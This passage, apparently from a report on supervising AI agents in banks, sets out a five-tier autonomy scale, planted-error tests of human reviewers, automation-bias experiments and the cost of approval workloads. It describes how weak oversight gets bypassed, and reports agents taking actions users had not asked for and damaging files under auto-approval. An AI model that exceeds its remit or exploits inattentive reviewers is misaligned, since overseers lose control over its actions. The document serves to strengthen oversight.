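| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over when it can't continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests, but can't act | Nobody needs to, since a person is doing the work | Summarises an earnings call |
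| T1 | Helps with one action at a time when asked | The person using it | Drafts one email to a client |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, and a person approves every material action | The person approving | Fills in a loan application, pausing before each write |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or at set triggers | A person, after a handover | Closes low-scoring trading alerts |
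| T4 | Acts without approval, inside limits that software enforces | The system itself, by moving to a safe state | Approves or declines card payments |

If nobody has specified a deployment's limits or fallback, it gets a U, for unprofiled, and the bank must fix it, suspend it or formally accept it as a high risk.

On Hsu and colleagues' scale, the reflexive approval described earlier turns a T2 agent into a T3 agent, which gets help only when it asks or meets a set trigger. An agent that has confidently misread a payment file does neither. A bank that believes it has a T2 agent will assume a person checks every late mark, but in practice nobody does.

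They also suggest that a well-built T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent with an inattentive supervisor. This is plausible for a one-hour card block, because the software can end the block automatically. The safe state is harder to identify after an agent has emailed a statement to the wrong person.

To find out which tier an agent is really in, they propose looking at several things in the approval log:

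- **Approval times.** If most approvals take two seconds, nobody is reading the case. Slow approvals prove less, since a reviewer can leave a case open while making tea.
- **Edits and rejections.** Reviewers who read properly should sometimes change or refuse a proposal, although, as with Hadaway's override rate, a low figure proves little when errors are rare.
- **What the screen shows.** Reviewers should see the particular account or record that the action will change.
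- **Planted errors.** The bank occasionally inserts a proposal that is clearly wrong, and software stops it from taking effect if the reviewer approves it.

Planted errors are the best of these tests because the bank knows the right answer. The bank needs to plant enough of them, because a team that catches 14 of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%. If it catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%. The errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who notices a late-payment mark on an account that closed in 2019 might still miss an unmatched payment.

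Hsu and colleagues give no cut-off for "reflexive", so two banks could assign the same log to different tiers. A bank could set its own cut-off in advance, for example by treating an agent as T3 whenever reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted errors.

### What experiments show about human checkers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. None of the following experiments used bank staff approving an agent's actions, and no published experiment of that kind seems to exist.

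The closest study is Yan's, which had 113 participants with no software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually. A second group had an AI model review the actions. The third set a rule in advance for each of four types of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never".

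People asked to approve each action still let through about 40% of the seven unwanted ones. People who set rules in advance let through about 60%, although they saw an average of 10.9 approval requests instead of 18. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in their group.

Eighteen requests are too few to be exhausting, so fatigue can't explain much of this. The participants may have found the extra actions reasonable. They also had nothing of their own at stake, whereas a bank employee has a written policy and a job to lose. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that fewer requests automatically lead to better decisions.

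*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public. Participants identified an object themselves before seeing an AI system's answer. They switched to a wrong AI answer at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Committing to their own answer first may have helped keep these rates low, whereas bank reviewers usually see the agent's proposal first. The experiment also measured only how often people followed wrong advice, not how often a reviewer would miss something the agent had left out.

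The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. A bank creates the same kind of extra work if reviewers can approve an action with one click but must fill in a form to reject it.

The best contrary evidence comes from *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which reviews studies of people using AI systems that explain their advice. Nine studies found automation bias, and the four that did not all had experts doing tasks from their own field. When studies with similar participants did find the bias, it was much weaker. Many of the stronger results came from paid online workers who had no stake in the answer. Trained fraud analysts may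 therefore do better than Yan's participants, at least on their first fifty cases of the day.

An approval request also has to make clear what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. A bank reviewer who sees "set status 71, account 4471" has much the same problem. "Report this customer as 30 days late to three bureaus; an unmatched payment of the same size arrived on 3 March" would take a few seconds longer to read but probably prevent a mistaken report.

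### Two thousand approvals a day

If a bank's agents ask for 2,000 approvals a day and a proper check takes three minutes, the checks take 100 hours a day. If each reviewer works seven hours a day, the bank needs about 15 people who do nothing else. If it hires three, they have about 38 seconds per case.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates approval fatigue with two imaginary systems, one that sends its reviewer five actions a day to approve and another that sends 500. By the 300th harmless request, the second reviewer is ready to approve anything.

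Suppose, as before, that 0.5% of the actions are wrong, which makes ten a day, and that a careful reviewer catches 70% of the errors they see. The bank could reduce the work in several ways:

| Approach | Review time | Errors stopped, out of 10 | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything carefully | 100 hours | 7 | Errors that look right on the screen |
| Check a random tenth | 10 hours | 0.7 | Nearly all isolated errors |
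| Group 1,500 similar cases into batches of 50, check five from each, and check the other 500 individually | 32.5 hours | 2.3 | The odd case in a batch |
| Narrow the tools so that 1,200 cases need no approval, and check the other 800 | 40 hours | 7.8 | Errors that the narrower tool still allows |

Sampling is much better at finding a fault shared by many cases than an isolated error, provided the bank holds the actions until the sample has been checked, as in the earlier refund example. If one bad rule had affected 20 of the 2,000 cases, checking a random tenth would have about a 77% chance of exposing it.

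Batching lets a reviewer judge the agent's reasoning once instead of 50 times. It suits fee refunds after a known system fault, where every case is alike. It is dangerous for late marks, because a customer in hardship looks like the other 49 in her batch until somebody opens her letter. Ordinary software, not the agent, should form the batches, as with the sorting of newly late loans.

The figure for narrower tools depends on an invented assumption about how many errors they prevent. Suppose the 1,200 cases are emailed statements, six of which would go to the wrong person, and the bank limits the tool to the address on file, as described earlier. If the limit prevents five of the six errors, the bank stops more errors than it would by checking everything, in less than half the time. If it prevents only two, because most of the addresses on file are out of date, the bank stops fewer than five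 of the day's ten errors. The reviewer would have caught 70% of the statement errors, so the narrower tool does better only if it prevents more than that. A bank can estimate how many it would prevent from past mistakes before changing anything.
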